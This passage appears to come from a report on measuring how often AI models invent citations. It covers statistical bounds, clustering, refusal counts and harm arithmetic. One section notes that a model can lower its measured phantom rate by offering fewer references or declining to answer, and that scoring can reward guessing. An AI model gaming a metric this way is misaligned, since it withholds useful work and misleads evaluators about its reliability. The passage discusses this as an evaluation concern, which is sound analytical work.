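A model with phantom rate p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of writing n independent references without a phantom. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a clean test we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen. (A two-sided 95% interval, like those for Sassen and Abt, has a slightly higher limit of about 3.7/n.)

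Showing that a rate of phantom citations is below one in 1,000 requires checking about 3,000 references and finding no phantoms. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Each phantom found raises the number of references needed.

| Phantoms found | References needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 5,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
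| 1 | 4,700 | 23,700 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 31,500 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 38,800 | 77,500 |

Even a good model will often fail a test of the minimum size. Suppose the limit is one phantom in 5,000 references, about the rate at computing conferences before AI, and a model's true rate is half that. The model has only a 22% chance of writing 15,000 references without a phantom. The test would need nearly 100,000 references to give it an 80% chance of passing.

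The error bars that evaluators usually report don't work at such low rates. The standard formula is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n),

which gives a margin of zero when a test finds no phantoms. If a model's true rate is 0.04%, about one test in seven with 5,000 references will find none, and the formula will then put the rate at exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried several methods on simulated tests with known answers. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which need only a few lines of code. The exact interval is also safe, but tends to be wider than necessary.

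All these methods assume that references are independent, but phantoms cluster by prompt. If a model has little information about a topic, several references in the same answer may be false. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error in a reading test with several questions on each passage. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of independent questions to a ninth, so with clustering that strong, 5,000 references would give only as much precision as about 550 independent ones.

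Miller's correction is not enough when phantoms are rare, because the corrected margin of error is still zero if the test finds none. A cautious evaluator can apply the 3/n rule to the number of prompts rather than references. Suppose a model answers 300 prompts with ten references each and produces no phantoms. Under the rule, up to 1% of its answers could still contain phantoms. If every reference in those answers were invented, up to 1% of its references would be phantoms, ten times the 0.1% limit for 3,000 independent references.

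It is therefore better to ask for a few references on many topics than many on a few, and to report the number of prompts. Running the same prompt ten times doesn't help much, since the answers are likely to share the same gaps. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, identifies repeated answers to one question as another source of clusters.

Models can also repeat correct references. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, the model cited the same review article for more than half of 15 topics. That review was one of only four articles whose details the model got completely right, and it accounted for most of the references that counted as fully accurate. Counting each work once would have made the model look much less reliable.

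### Refusals and the number of references offered

A model can lower its phantom rate by offering only famous papers or by declining to answer. Suppose two models are each asked for 1,000 references. One supplies all 1,000, including ten phantoms, while the other supplies 200, including two. Both have a phantom rate of 1%, but the first provides 990 real references and the second only 198.

Counting refusals as errors doesn't solve the problem. *EconCausal* (2025) reports a test in which 19 models had to name the papers behind 68 findings in economics and finance without searching. Closed models gave the right title, journal and at least one author in 22.7% of cases on average, and open models in 0.6%. Answering "unknown" counted as a failure, so the remaining 77.3% and 99.4% include refusals and garbled references as well as phantoms. Kalai and colleagues showed that such scoring also rewards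 guessing.

Evaluators should therefore report how many references users requested, how many the model offered, how many of those were real and relevant, how many were phantoms, and how often the model declined. Readers can then calculate the rate that matters for their own use.

The number offered per answer can matter more than the rate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also covers systems that search in many steps and write long reports. One of these, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them appeared to be invented. GPT-4.1 with search gave about 3.4, of which 5.4% appeared invented. The first system's rate was about two and a half times as high, but a reader would meet about 15 invented links per question, compared with one in every five or six questions for GPT-4.1. (These counts may include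 some real pages that had gone offline without leaving an archived copy.)

Corrections can also change how many links a model gives. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question before it had the link checker, and 11 with the checker on a sample of the same questions. Its failure rate may therefore have improved partly because it offered fewer doubtful links. Whether that helps or hurts the reader depends on what else it left out.

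### Two phantoms in 5,000 references

Suppose a model answers 500 prompts with ten references each, never declines, and produces two phantoms. Its observed rate is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.14%, and the Wilson interval from 0.01% to 0.15%. The standard formula gives −0.02% to 0.10%, which includes impossible negative rates and sets the upper limit too low. If both phantoms were in the same answer, and answers with any phantoms usually contain two, the exact upper limit rises to about 0.22%.

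By the standard of published human work, the result is undecided. The observed rate is twice the 0.02% found at computing conferences before AI, but a model with a true rate of 0.02% would produce two or more phantoms in about 26% of such tests. The model has not clearly passed even against the most generous baseline, 0.1%, because the upper limit on its rate is higher. The comparison also depends on whether the 5,000 references are raw output or come from finished papers. If they are raw and authors would catch half of the phantoms, the expected rate in published papers is about 0.02%, the same as before AI.

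Whether the model matches a careful professional depends on the task. If it wrote the references from memory, it almost certainly did better than a person could. The library users in Ann Arbor often had the wrong author for a work they were looking for, and few researchers could write a hundred correct references from memory, let alone 5,000.

If the model had search, the result is less impressive. Its rate is clearly below Sassen's and Abt's 0.3% to 0.4%, even allowing for chance, but that is a lenient standard. The model could be better or worse than a careful professional who has web search.

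Under the near-zero standard, a model with search has not passed, because the developer has to show that its true rate is low enough. If the limit is one in 10,000, this result doesn't prove that the rate is too high, since a model exactly at the limit would produce two or more phantoms in about 9% of tests this size. But showing that the rate is low enough would take 63,000 references with no more than two phantoms. Finding out why the lookup missed these two would also be worthwhile, because a bigger test won't fix a lookup that accepts index records made from other papers' references.

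To apply the harm standard, suppose the model writes a million references a day. At a rate of 0.04%, it would produce 400 phantoms a day, with a range of about 50 to 1,400 from the exact interval. That is 146,000 a year, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the phantoms that entered four large archives in 2025. However, the phantoms in the archives had already survived any checking, and most of the model's would never reach a published paper.

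The harm depends on what happens to those 400 phantoms. Suppose, for illustration, that users catch 90% of them and spend five minutes on each, while each one they miss wastes two hours of other people's time. The 360 they catch take 30 hours and the 40 they miss take 80, for a total of 110 hours a day. If the limit were 50 hours, the phantom rate would have to fall to about 0.018%. If users caught only half of the phantoms, the total would rise to about 417 hours with no change in the model. A company could do as much good by making references easier to check as by making the model more accurate.

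Rare but serious harm could outweigh the wasted time. At $30 an hour, the 110 wasted hours cost $3,300. If one in 10,000 uncaught phantoms caused $1 million of harm, for example through a wrong medical decision, that would add an average of $4,000 a day. Nobody knows whether the true figure is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, so a model acceptable for general use may not be acceptable in a hospital.

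By the same arithmetic, pushing the phantom rate toward zero is worthwhile only up to a point. Suppose the company adds a checker that removes every phantom but also wrongly removes 1% of genuine references. Users would lose about 10,000 real references a day. Replacing them at a minute each would take 167 hours, more than the 110 hours the checker saves. Under these assumptions, the checker is worth using only if it wrongly removes less than about 0.7% of genuine references. The best checkers in the tests by Kim and Shi and their colleagues wrongly flagged 3.5% or more of the genuine references in realistic bibliographies. Marking a doubtful reference as unverified would burden users much less than deleting it, and would let someone who can look for the work decide whether to keep it.
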